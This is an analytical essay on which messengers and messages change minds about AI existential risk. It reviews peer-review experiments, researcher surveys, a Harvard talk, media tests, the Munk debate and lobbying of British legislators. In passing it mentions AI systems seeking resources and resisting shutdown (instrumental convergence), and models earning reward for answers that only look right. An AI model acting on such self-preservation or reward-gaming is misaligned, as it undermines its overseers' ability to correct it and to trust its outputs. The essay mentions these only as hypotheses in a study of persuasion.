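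The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explicitly sets aside who wrote the book it reviews, saying that when a book claims everyone is going to die, the only thing that matters is whether the claim is correct. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) begins with a bleak post Yudkowsky published on April Fool's Day in 2022, but the objection in its title is to the argument.

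Several reviewers disliked the style but took the warning seriously. Transformer's *Book Review* compares Yudkowsky to a figure from Greek tragedy because his warnings about powerful AI helped inspire people to try to build it. It says the book should be a wake-up call but is "such a chore to read". According to the encyclopedia article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Publishers Weekly* found some parables less effective than others and complained that the book presents very few opposing views, but still called it a warning that "deserves to be reckoned with". *Kirkus Reviews* was simply positive, calling the book "timely and terrifying".

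The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has long shared many of Yudkowsky's concerns, was among the most favourable reviewers. In his *Book Review* he calls the book the best long explanation of why everyone would die. He accepts nearly all of its reasoning but is less confident in the conclusion, and would put "probably" before "dies".

Clara Collier's *Asterisk* review, *More Was Possible*, shows why style and argument can be hard to separate. She finds the book more accessible and slightly less condescending than the authors' earlier writing, but also much less coherent, with examples that don't quite make sense and premises that it never fully explains. The authors may have left out some of the detail that an expert reader wants because they were writing for a general audience. Collier had already read a great deal about AI safety, and she says of the book's intended readers, "I can't begin to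 guess if they'll find it convincing."

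## What persuades AI researchers

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that people who can check an argument will care less about who makes it. Peer review, in which a journal or conference asks a few researchers in the same field to judge a paper before publishing it, is a good test of this. The reviewers have the training to follow the argument, access to the full text, and a duty to find its faults.

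### A Nobel laureate and a novice

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent reviewers a finance paper by two economists at the same university. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel memorial prize in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was at the start of his career and had 42. The manuscript showed either Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The journal's editor sent out about 3,300 invitations, and the main comparison uses 313 reports from reviewers who had agreed to review before seeing any name:

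| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

The odds of rejection were about 6.5 times as high under Inoua's name as under Smith's. A standard formula converts that ratio into Cohen's d:

ln(6.5) × √3 ÷ π ≈ 1.0

Kumkale and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.46 for people who knew a lot about a subject but had no opinion on it yet, which roughly describes a reviewer opening a new paper. A larger effect is not surprising here, because a laureate and a novice are further apart than most pairs of speakers. But expertise was predicted to shrink the effect, and it was very large.

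The paper's quality was hard to judge. Of the reviewers who saw no name, about half wanted to reject it and about a quarter wanted to accept it or ask for only minor changes. Reputation could therefore bias how the others read it. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, and even that the figures and tables were appropriate. A reviewer might sensibly trust a laureate on things the text doesn't reveal, such as how carefully he handled the data, but that hardly justifies judging the figures more favorably, since every reviewer could see them.

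Reviewers who replied to the invitation were also more likely to accept when it named Smith as the author: 39% agreed to review, compared with 29% when it named Inoua and 31% when it named nobody.

The experiment used one paper, one laureate and one field. A reviewer may also recommend publishing a laureate's paper while doubting its conclusion, because they think other economists should see it.

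### Famous names in computer science

Computer scientists have also tested, at their own conferences, whether knowing who wrote a paper affects how reviewers judge it. Reviewers see the authors' names in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) assigned every paper submitted to a web search and data mining conference to two reviewers of each kind. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company. If a paper from a top company had a 25% chance of a positive review with the names hidden, showing them would raise that to about 41%.

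Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted before reviewing, and those who could see author names favoured papers from top institutions. Some of the difference may therefore come from who chose to read a paper rather than how they judged it.

The evidence closest to AI comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference that began hiding authors' names in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) analysed 5,027 submissions. Scores for the most-cited third of authors fell after the change, while scores for everyone else stayed about the same. Reviewers of the same paper also disagreed more, as would be expected if famous names had previously made their scores more similar.

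The fall in scores did not significantly change which papers the conference accepted, probably because many of the famous authors' papers were good enough to get in anyway. A simpler analysis, which assumed that the effect grew steadily with fame, showed no effect. Sun and colleagues compared different years, so something else could have changed between 2017 and 2018. However, scores did not shift in the same way between 2018 and 2019, when the conference hid the names in both years.

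*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* analyzed 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the papers when reviewers could see authors' names. However, Sun and colleagues cite a study in which more productive authors did better when reviewers could not see who they were.

Reviews of machine learning papers leave plenty of room for such cues to have an influence. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment in which the NeurIPS conference, another of the field's largest, had two separate committees review some submissions. The results implied that a committee choosing again would accept only 38% to 64% of the same papers. If trained reviewers disagree this much about finished experiments, reputation probably also influences the engineer at the public meeting when he hears a forecast about systems that don't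 exist yet.

### Eight introductions to AI safety

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot study of which introductions to AI safety appealed to machine learning researchers. They randomly selected authors from three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning), and about 28 of them read or watched the same eight pieces. The researchers rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked and agreed with each piece and how informative it was. Several pieces concerned alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend.

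The table ranks the pieces, with a range where several were roughly tied. Gates and Burns did not give Christiano's talk a rank for agreement.

| Piece | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, posts on how AI changes as it grows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, talk on what AI researchers think of AI risk | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, essay urging language researchers to engage with safety | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
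| John Schulman, replies to frequent arguments about alignment | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Stuart Russell, essay on myths about AI risk | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Paul Christiano, talk on alignment research | 6–7 | – | 4–7 |
| Ajeya Cotra, essay on why alignment could be hard | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joe Carlsmith, talk on AI that seeks power | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical pieces written for their field, usually by someone in it. Steinhardt, Bowman and Russell were professors who worked on AI and Schulman had co-founded OpenAI, while Carlsmith is a philosopher and Cotra worked for a philanthropic foundation. In their comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and wanted empirical evidence and writing that was "realistic" rather than "speculative". They disliked philosophical arguments, an emphasis on fear and a focus on human extinction.

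This result could reflect a messenger effect, a preference for a certain style, or a reaction to what the pieces claimed. The study's design cannot separate these explanations, because each piece had one author, one style and one argument. Steinhardt's posts came from a machine learning professor, drew on the behaviour of real systems and made modest claims, and any of those could explain why they came first. Even the complaint that a piece is speculative may depend on who wrote it, since a reader who respects the author might call the same passage thought-provoking.

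Two of the pieces fit the messenger explanation badly. Gates was not an AI researcher but came second, and Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI but finished near the bottom. Gates's ranking needs some caution because participants knew that Gates was running the study and had not yet paid them, although they seemed willing to criticise the talk. Everyone also went through the pieces in the same order, so earlier pieces may have affected reactions to later ones.

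Some readers of the results objected that the best-liked pieces contained the least about extinction. The selection from Steinhardt barely mentioned alignment, and many researchers would accept its main point, that AI systems can change in kind as they grow, without worrying about AI risk. Cotra and Carlsmith, by contrast, argued directly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Gates and Burns asked whether researchers liked each piece, agreed with it and found it informative, but not whether it had changed their minds about the risk, so an excellent article on an unrelated subject could have scored highest.

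The objection does not apply to Gates's talk, which dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout. The talk reported interviews with people much like the audience, so it could address their likely objections. One person in the discussion also defended the gentler pieces, arguing that a researcher who starts thinking about how AI changes with scale may be more open to the full argument months later. Nobody followed up with the participants to check whether this happened.

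Experimenters could use Huber and colleagues' method to test what persuades AI researchers. They could write a technical and a philosophical version of one argument, with the same conclusion about extinction, and show each version either under a machine learning professor's name or with no name. Readers would estimate the risk before and after reading. Detecting a difference of d = 0.5 between two versions would require about 64 researchers per version.

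### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Researchers who are not worried about AI risk may simply never have encountered the arguments for worrying. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about 10% of the 1,090 emailed. Most were academics, and 9% were AI safety researchers. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstated those risks.

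Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. It refers to the tendency of systems with very different aims to seek resources and avoid being switched off, which is central to the AI risk argument. Another 58% had never heard of "scalable oversight", which means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, or knew only the name.

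People who knew more AI safety terms tended to be more worried about AI risks. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

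Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, which would make explaining the research a good way to persuade people. But the survey measured everything at one time, and scepticism could easily be the reason some researchers don't know the research. Those who already suspect that AI is dangerous have more reason to read about how it might resist control than those who think the idea is silly.

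The safety researchers could also account for the correlation by themselves. They knew the terms because of their jobs, and most came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.5 standard deviations below that of the academics and industry staff. Suppose they were also two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, and that among everyone else familiarity had nothing to do with concern. The correlation across the whole sample would then be:

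0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × (−1.5) ≈ −0.25

That is slightly stronger than the correlation Field found. The gap of two standard deviations is a guess, though a plausible one for people who work on the subject. Recalculating without the safety researchers would show whether any correlation remains.

Researchers may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some had accepted much of instrumental convergence without recognising its name. 41% were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning courses, which suggests that not knowing one term is weak evidence that researchers don't understand their subject.

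Field tried to change participants' minds by having each read one of four short passages: Russell's essay, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that did not mention catastrophe. Readers found Russell's the most convincing, but none of the passages clearly changed their opinions. Only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around d = 0.85 or larger. The result does not rule out that explanation works, especially since reading a five-minute extract is a poor substitute for knowing a body of research.

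There is a little more evidence that experts are hard to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that at a Harvard event on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, no self-described expert raised their estimate of the risk and 20% lowered it. This fits the view that explanation helps people who don't yet know the arguments, since experts would already know them, but it also fits the view that experts have made up their minds.

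Comments from Field's participants suggest what they wanted instead. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to the content, arguing that trends on a graph need not continue. A third said the reasoning smelled of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's books. This participant went on to give a reason, but had also recognised a type of author they disliked.

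### A technical reply to a podcast

In February 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky said on the podcast *Bankless* that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of such a disaster at about 5%, published a long reply the following month. Pope had noticed that optimists tended to attack the conclusion as implausible without answering the specific arguments for it, so he went through the interview claim by claim.

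Much of the reply concerned Yudkowsky's analogy between evolution and AI training, this time using people's taste for ice cream. Pope answered that the two processes work differently. Evolution shaped how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and each person then learns their values over a lifetime. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't reward them for caring about it. Developers, by contrast, can directly reward an AI for particular behaviour. People like ice cream because they ate it and found it rewarding, and Pope concluded that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for behaviour they don't want.

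A defender of the analogy can reply that developers often can't tell which behaviour they are rewarding. If a model learns to produce answers that only look right, its graders will unknowingly reward it for that. Experiments on real models can inform this disagreement, and the two sides can argue it without mentioning each other's qualifications or appearance.

Yudkowsky responded to Pope's long reply by asking for its single strongest point, and wondered why Pope had chosen to criticize an off-the-cuff podcast rather than Yudkowsky's more detailed writing. Anyone who warns the public faces this difficulty, because a nurse needs a short version with a vivid analogy, but an engineer listening to the same podcast may mistake the analogy for the whole case.

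Pope's reply fits the elaboration likelihood model's prediction for a motivated expert, but it is one example, and he was already deeply interested in the subject. The speaker's identity probably mattered before he started writing. Many people with no reputation have predicted that AI will kill everyone, and researchers seldom write long rebuttals to them. Yudkowsky's fame may have gotten an expert to read his argument closely, as Smith's name did for the finance paper when the invitations went out.

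### New abilities and new incidents

For many researchers, the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do, and new systems give more direct evidence of that than a different speaker can. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could still answer "misinformation". Researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment (5% compared with 1%), and much less likely to name hype (2% compared with 10%).

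Forecasts made in May and June 2026 depend on capabilities in a similar way. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. The median answer was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Suppose an expert who holds both of those views, and for simplicity considers only those two possibilities, thinks rapid progress 20% likely. After trying a new model, the expert raises that to 60%. The overall estimate of catastrophe goes from

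(0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 2%) = 3.6%

to

(0.6 × 10%) + (0.4 × 2%) = 6.8%

The estimate nearly doubles although nobody has offered the expert a new argument about danger.

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Between the two surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. But the median probability they gave to an outcome as bad as extinction was 5% both times. Different people answered each year, and some may have chosen 5% to mean "unlikely but possible", so the median might not reflect a modest change in concern.

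Using a new system can change an expert's view of what AI can do. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and expected them to need another decade. Two months later he tried new coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He had changed his mind about AI's capabilities, but this does not mean he had come to fear them.

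Capabilities are also prominent among the reasons worried insiders give. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included John Schulman, whose essay Gates and Burns had tested four years earlier. Another signatory, Stephanie Chan, described being "surprised again and again at how rapidly the technology advances". Dawn Song pointed to tests in which AI agents had found and exploited weaknesses in real software. These are the reasons people chose to publish, and the statement doesn't record what the signatories had thought a year before.

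In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that his posts prompted researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to speak out too. But Coxon said that senior people had already been voicing these fears in private while toning them down for the press. If so, his posts made his colleagues more willing to speak publicly without changing what they believed.

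Paul Christiano's statement that week is better evidence of a changed opinion. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano said he "now" saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He had worked on that danger for years, so he had probably changed his mind about how soon to expect it. By November, a survey covered by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. People can support such action because they worry about jobs or misuse, not only extinction.

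Separating the effect of events from the effect of speakers would require questioning the same researchers repeatedly, including before and after a major incident or release. Such a study could also track how they respond to reassuring news. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that researchers who feared AI stayed worried in late 2025, when progress seemed to have slowed. Stuart Russell said their case "isn't about imminence", because a danger that arrives later is still a danger. That position is consistent, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought slower progress would lower the risk by giving society more time to adapt. On that view, a real slowdown should have made the worried researchers at least slightly less worried.

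## Which communicators of AI risk have changed minds

People who campaign on AI risk have credited Stephen Hawking, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the YouTuber Robert Miles and others with winning over the public. Here, an effective communicator is someone who makes an audience believe in the danger more, worry about it more or support a policy more than it otherwise would have, with the change lasting for weeks or months.

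Crediting the speaker rather than the argument also requires a comparison with someone else making the same case. In an invented example, people who hear no warning put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% on average. People who hear a professor put it at 16%, and people who hear an unknown actor read the professor's script put it at 15%:

effect of the warning: 16 − 10 = 6 points

messenger effect: 16 − 15 = 1 point

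The professor has changed minds, but the actor would have been nearly as persuasive. The experiment with fearful and hopeful articles included a comparison group that read no warning. Most studies of real communicators have no such group and only question the same people before and after the warning.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models may be better placed to interpret human goals because they learn from human data. The audience answered the same questions anonymously before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

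Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. People who had heard little about the subject moved most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
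|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, familiarity with the subject had made no clear difference to people's estimates, so the newcomers were not catching up with better-informed people. Afterwards, those who knew least tended to be the most worried. A sceptic could say that they had not yet heard the best replies to Soares, and Soares could answer that they had fewer fixed opinions to defend.

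The ten self-described experts are too few to settle this. If experts were as likely to raise their estimates as people who knew "a great deal" (22%), none of ten would do so about 8% of the time:

0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08

The experts may therefore have been no harder to persuade than other well-read attendees.

The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and before Soares spoke, their average estimate was about three times that of AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Respondents also chose ranges instead of giving exact percentages, so someone who moved from 59% to 61% counted as having moved 20 points.

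Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an interest in a good result. Anonymous polling makes it harder for a speaker to influence individual answers, but people who have just heard a talk may still feel they ought to agree with it. An author in his position might also be less inclined to write up a talk that changed no minds.

The study provides evidence that people changed their beliefs and the priority they gave the risk. It had no follow-up, so the change may have faded within a week. It also had no other speaker give the talk to a similar audience.

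### Hawking or Barrat?

*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023) describes an early test of real news items, run by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers. In December 2022, ten groups of 50 people each read an article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

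A CNN clip about Hawking's warnings did especially well, and two readers of the results disagreed about why. Geoffrey Miller suggested that it worked because Hawking was a respected scientist with a reputation as a genius, and was less divisive than Elon Musk or the YouTuber PewDiePie, who appeared in other videos. Jakub Kraus replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well. He also pointed out that all but the first 80 seconds of the CNN clip, which runs for 5 minutes 51 seconds, is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker and author. Kraus thought Barrat was an excellent speaker and suspected that his smooth delivery explained the result.

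Barrat's interview takes up about 77% of the clip, so Kraus was right to doubt that Hawking deserved all the credit. But his comparison with the CNBC article is weak, because videos generally did better than articles. Hawking's name might also carry more weight when viewers see him. Showing some people the clip without its first 80 seconds, and others a version with an actor reading Barrat's answers, would separate the two explanations.

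The Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items in April 2023, again with 50 people each, this time all in the United States. It added a question about concern, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Item | Change in estimated chance of extinction | Change in concern | Had some trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Time*, by Yudkowsky | +11 points | +1.3 | over 80% |
| CNBC | +9 points | +1.3 | over 80% |
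| CNN | +9 points | +1.5 | over 80% |
| *The Economist* | +8 points | +1.5 | over 80% |
| Fox News video | +8 points | +0.7 | 62% |
| Fox News article | +4 points | +0.9 | 55% |
| *Time*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | +4 points | +1.3 | over 80% |

Yudkowsky's article raised belief most, while Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy's raised it least. Both appeared in *Time*, so the magazine's reputation cannot explain the gap. Barten runs the Observatory, which evidently did not bias the test in his favour. The critic who asked Yudkowsky to stick to writing could cite this result, since his readers did not see him speak. However, the two articles made different arguments, and they raised concern by the same amount.

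The gap in belief could also be due to chance. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of 50 would be:

1.96 × 20 × √(2 ÷ 50) ≈ 8 points

The observed gap was 7 points.

The Observatory concluded that outlets with a good reputation are more persuasive, but the Fox News video raised belief about as much as *The Economist* did. The researcher Peter Wildeford warned that people on Prolific, the recruitment site the Observatory used, are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Such people would probably trust CNN more than Fox News, so a more conservative sample might have reversed the ranking.

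These tests measured belief and, in the second round, concern. They had no group that saw an unrelated item and no later follow-up.

### Arguments without a speaker

Some of the change in opinion after a talk or an article would happen regardless of who made the argument. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave people largely powerless, read one of eleven short arguments, and then gave their estimate again.

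In the first poll, which paired each argument with counterarguments, 7 people raised their estimates, 21 lowered them and 12 did not change them. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The main poll of 500 people left out the counterarguments. In that poll, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

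Adding counterarguments therefore seems to have reversed the effect, although AI Impacts compared separate polls and did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments. One reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply. The Harvard event did roughly that, since Soares could answer Kestin's objections, and estimates there still rose. A speaker who can reply may be more persuasive than a page that leaves objections unanswered, but the Harvard audience was also much more sympathetic from the start.

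One of the eleven "arguments" was a decoy, merely the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. It was among the three worst at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. A high rating for an argument is therefore poor evidence that it changed anyone's mind. Participants' estimates also changed more, both up and down, when they answered with a slider, probably because they couldn't return it to their earlier number.

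This is a problem for the Observatory's other measure, the share of people who became more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction. That share averaged 40% in its first test, but the Observatory counted people who became less aware as unchanged. Using the same method, AI Impacts could have reported that 20% of people became more worried and left out the 15% who became less worried.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. It cited experts as giving human extinction a "substantial" probability, such as 5%. But participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, so the experts' figure was reassuringly low for many of them. With only about 45 people per argument, the last-place result could be due to chance. Still, a speaker who quotes a probability to alarm an audience should first find out how likely the audience already thinks the outcome is.

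Messages about AI risk look much more persuasive when people are asked whether their views have changed. Noah Wilson randomly assigned 100 people, 20 of them friends and relatives, to read one of four short texts on AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned, and about as many said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. The four texts, one of which described experts' fears, did not differ significantly in their effects. Wilson did not measure participants' views beforehand, and they could easily guess which answer he hoped for.

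Hou and colleagues' test of alarming articles also showed that readers can change their views without a speaker they admire. To show that a famous communicator makes a difference, a study therefore has to find that the communicator changes more minds than either a plain text or no message.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Changing the topic may matter more than changing the speaker. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

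Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. A message's theme made more difference than its persuasive tactic, such as describing a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. They suggest three reasons why messages about extinction do badly: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test doesn't show which of these reasons is right, or that extinction messages fail. People had to choose between messages, so some would win and others lose even if all 18 would have increased support for action or none would. The researchers also work for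 organisations that campaign on AI or advise on policy, and had already argued for this approach on other grounds.

A message can also win support for the wrong measure. Someone alarmed about jobs may want retraining schemes, which would not stop an AI system from escaping control. The test predates the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which gave speakers a concrete example of the kind that horrified Engagious' focus groups.

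Campaigners who talk about extinction have little reason to fear that it will make people worry less about AI's other risks. The University of Zurich reports that in experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), people who read apocalyptic warnings remained concerned about AI's present harms.

Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages changed their beliefs, concern or policy support. They did not vary the speaker, so their results cannot show that the topic matters more than the speaker. An experiment could compare the two by having a professor and a company head each give one talk on jobs and one on extinction.

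### The Munk Debate

In June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued before a Canadian audience that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The organisers polled the audience before and after, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing towards LeCun and Mitchell, who won.

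At the start of Bengio and Tegmark's debate about AI x-risk, 67% of the audience agreed that AI posed an existential threat, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. The voting system then failed, and the organisers collected the final votes by email. They first announced that agreement had fallen to 61%, but later corrected this to 64% (von Wendt, 2023, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, and the discussion below it).

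Differences in who answered the email could explain that whole fall. If 30% of the people who had agreed replied, and 34% of those who had disagreed, agreement would drop from 67% to 64% without anyone changing their mind:

(0.67 × 0.30) ÷ (0.67 × 0.30 + 0.33 × 0.34) ≈ 0.64

More of the audience may have changed their minds than the 3% that Munk Debates (2023) announced, because the votes show only the net change. The result would be the same if 20% of the audience had switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side and 17% had switched to Bengio and Tegmark's.

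Viewers explained the swing in the debate's vote in different ways, though the swing may not have happened. Von Wendt, who admitted to being heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, speculated that Mitchell's dismissiveness had made LeCun look moderate. One commenter thought Mitchell came across as confident and full of common sense. Another thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points, but moved towards Bengio because the sceptics' arguments were already familiar.

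Even a reliable vote on the debate could not have separated the effect of the speakers from the effect of their arguments, because Bengio and LeCun, though they share a Turing Award, made different arguments.

### Briefing legislators

ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligent AI, briefs politicians in person and asks them to sign a public statement. The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called for action on the risk of extinction, that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), lgonza and a co-author report that 125 British parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, after 16 months and more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of politicians who had not previously supported the campaign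 signed after a meeting.

Signing is public and carries some political risk, so it is stronger evidence of support for a policy than an answer on an anonymous form. It is less informative about belief, because a politician who wants AI companies regulated for other reasons could sign while thinking extinction very unlikely.

lgonza and the co-author compare the campaign with eight others, and disclose that both belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI. One comparison is with Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won over 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's 125 supporters in 16 months come to 94 a year, but 32 of them sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. At Westminster alone, its rate was:

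93 ÷ 16 × 12 ≈ 70 a year

That is still faster than Zero Hour, and on a much less familiar subject. But only about half of those 93 were MPs, or roughly 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, was faster, signing up 87 MPs in about 12 months.

ControlAI's Leticia García Martínez gave 140 of the introductory briefings, 126 to politicians and the rest to their staff. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls staffers and MPs predicting that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 politicians did. This is compatible with the message test, because politicians in a meeting can ask questions, unlike people choosing between 18 short messages.

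García Martínez recommends "competence over confidence". She thinks politicians are used to confident people trying to influence them, and that they respond better to someone who knows the details, says how certain a claim is and admits when a question is outside their expertise. She also advises wearing a suit. Her experience is some evidence for this advice, but she did not test it by randomly varying how confidently she briefed politicians or what she wore.

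García Martínez reports that recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, when politicians began introducing their colleagues. This suggests that some signatories were responding to people they already knew, which is consistent with research on shared identity. She also gives some of the credit to events, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. According to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), the campaign's public advocates now include Luciana Berger, a former MP who sits in the House of Lords.

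Politicians who accept a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation. ControlAI could account for this by inviting MPs in random order. If MPs invited early signed more often than those not yet invited, the invitations would explain the difference. ControlAI could also test whether the messenger matters by randomly assigning a professor to half the meetings and a campaigner to the other half.

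One signatory, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also introduced ControlAI's draft bill against superintelligent AI as a private member's bill. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

### Video makers

YouTube videos can reach far more people than meetings or talks. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated in September 2025 how much attention each channel won per dollar. They multiplied the minutes people watched by three weights:

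quality-adjusted minutes = minutes watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

"Audience" is how influential the viewers are, "fidelity" is how well a video conveys an important message, and "alignment" is how closely that message matches the one the assessor wants to spread. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, while a Super Bowl advertisement would produce about 24, excluding production costs.

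The weights are largely personal judgements. Robert Miles's audience received a 12 and that of Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, a 4, so the audience weights alone triple Miles's score relative to the channel's. Some of the data were also wrong. One creator complained that the estimate for his short videos understated their viewing time by a factor of ten and overstated their cost. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389. He added that some podcasts had bought views through advertising.

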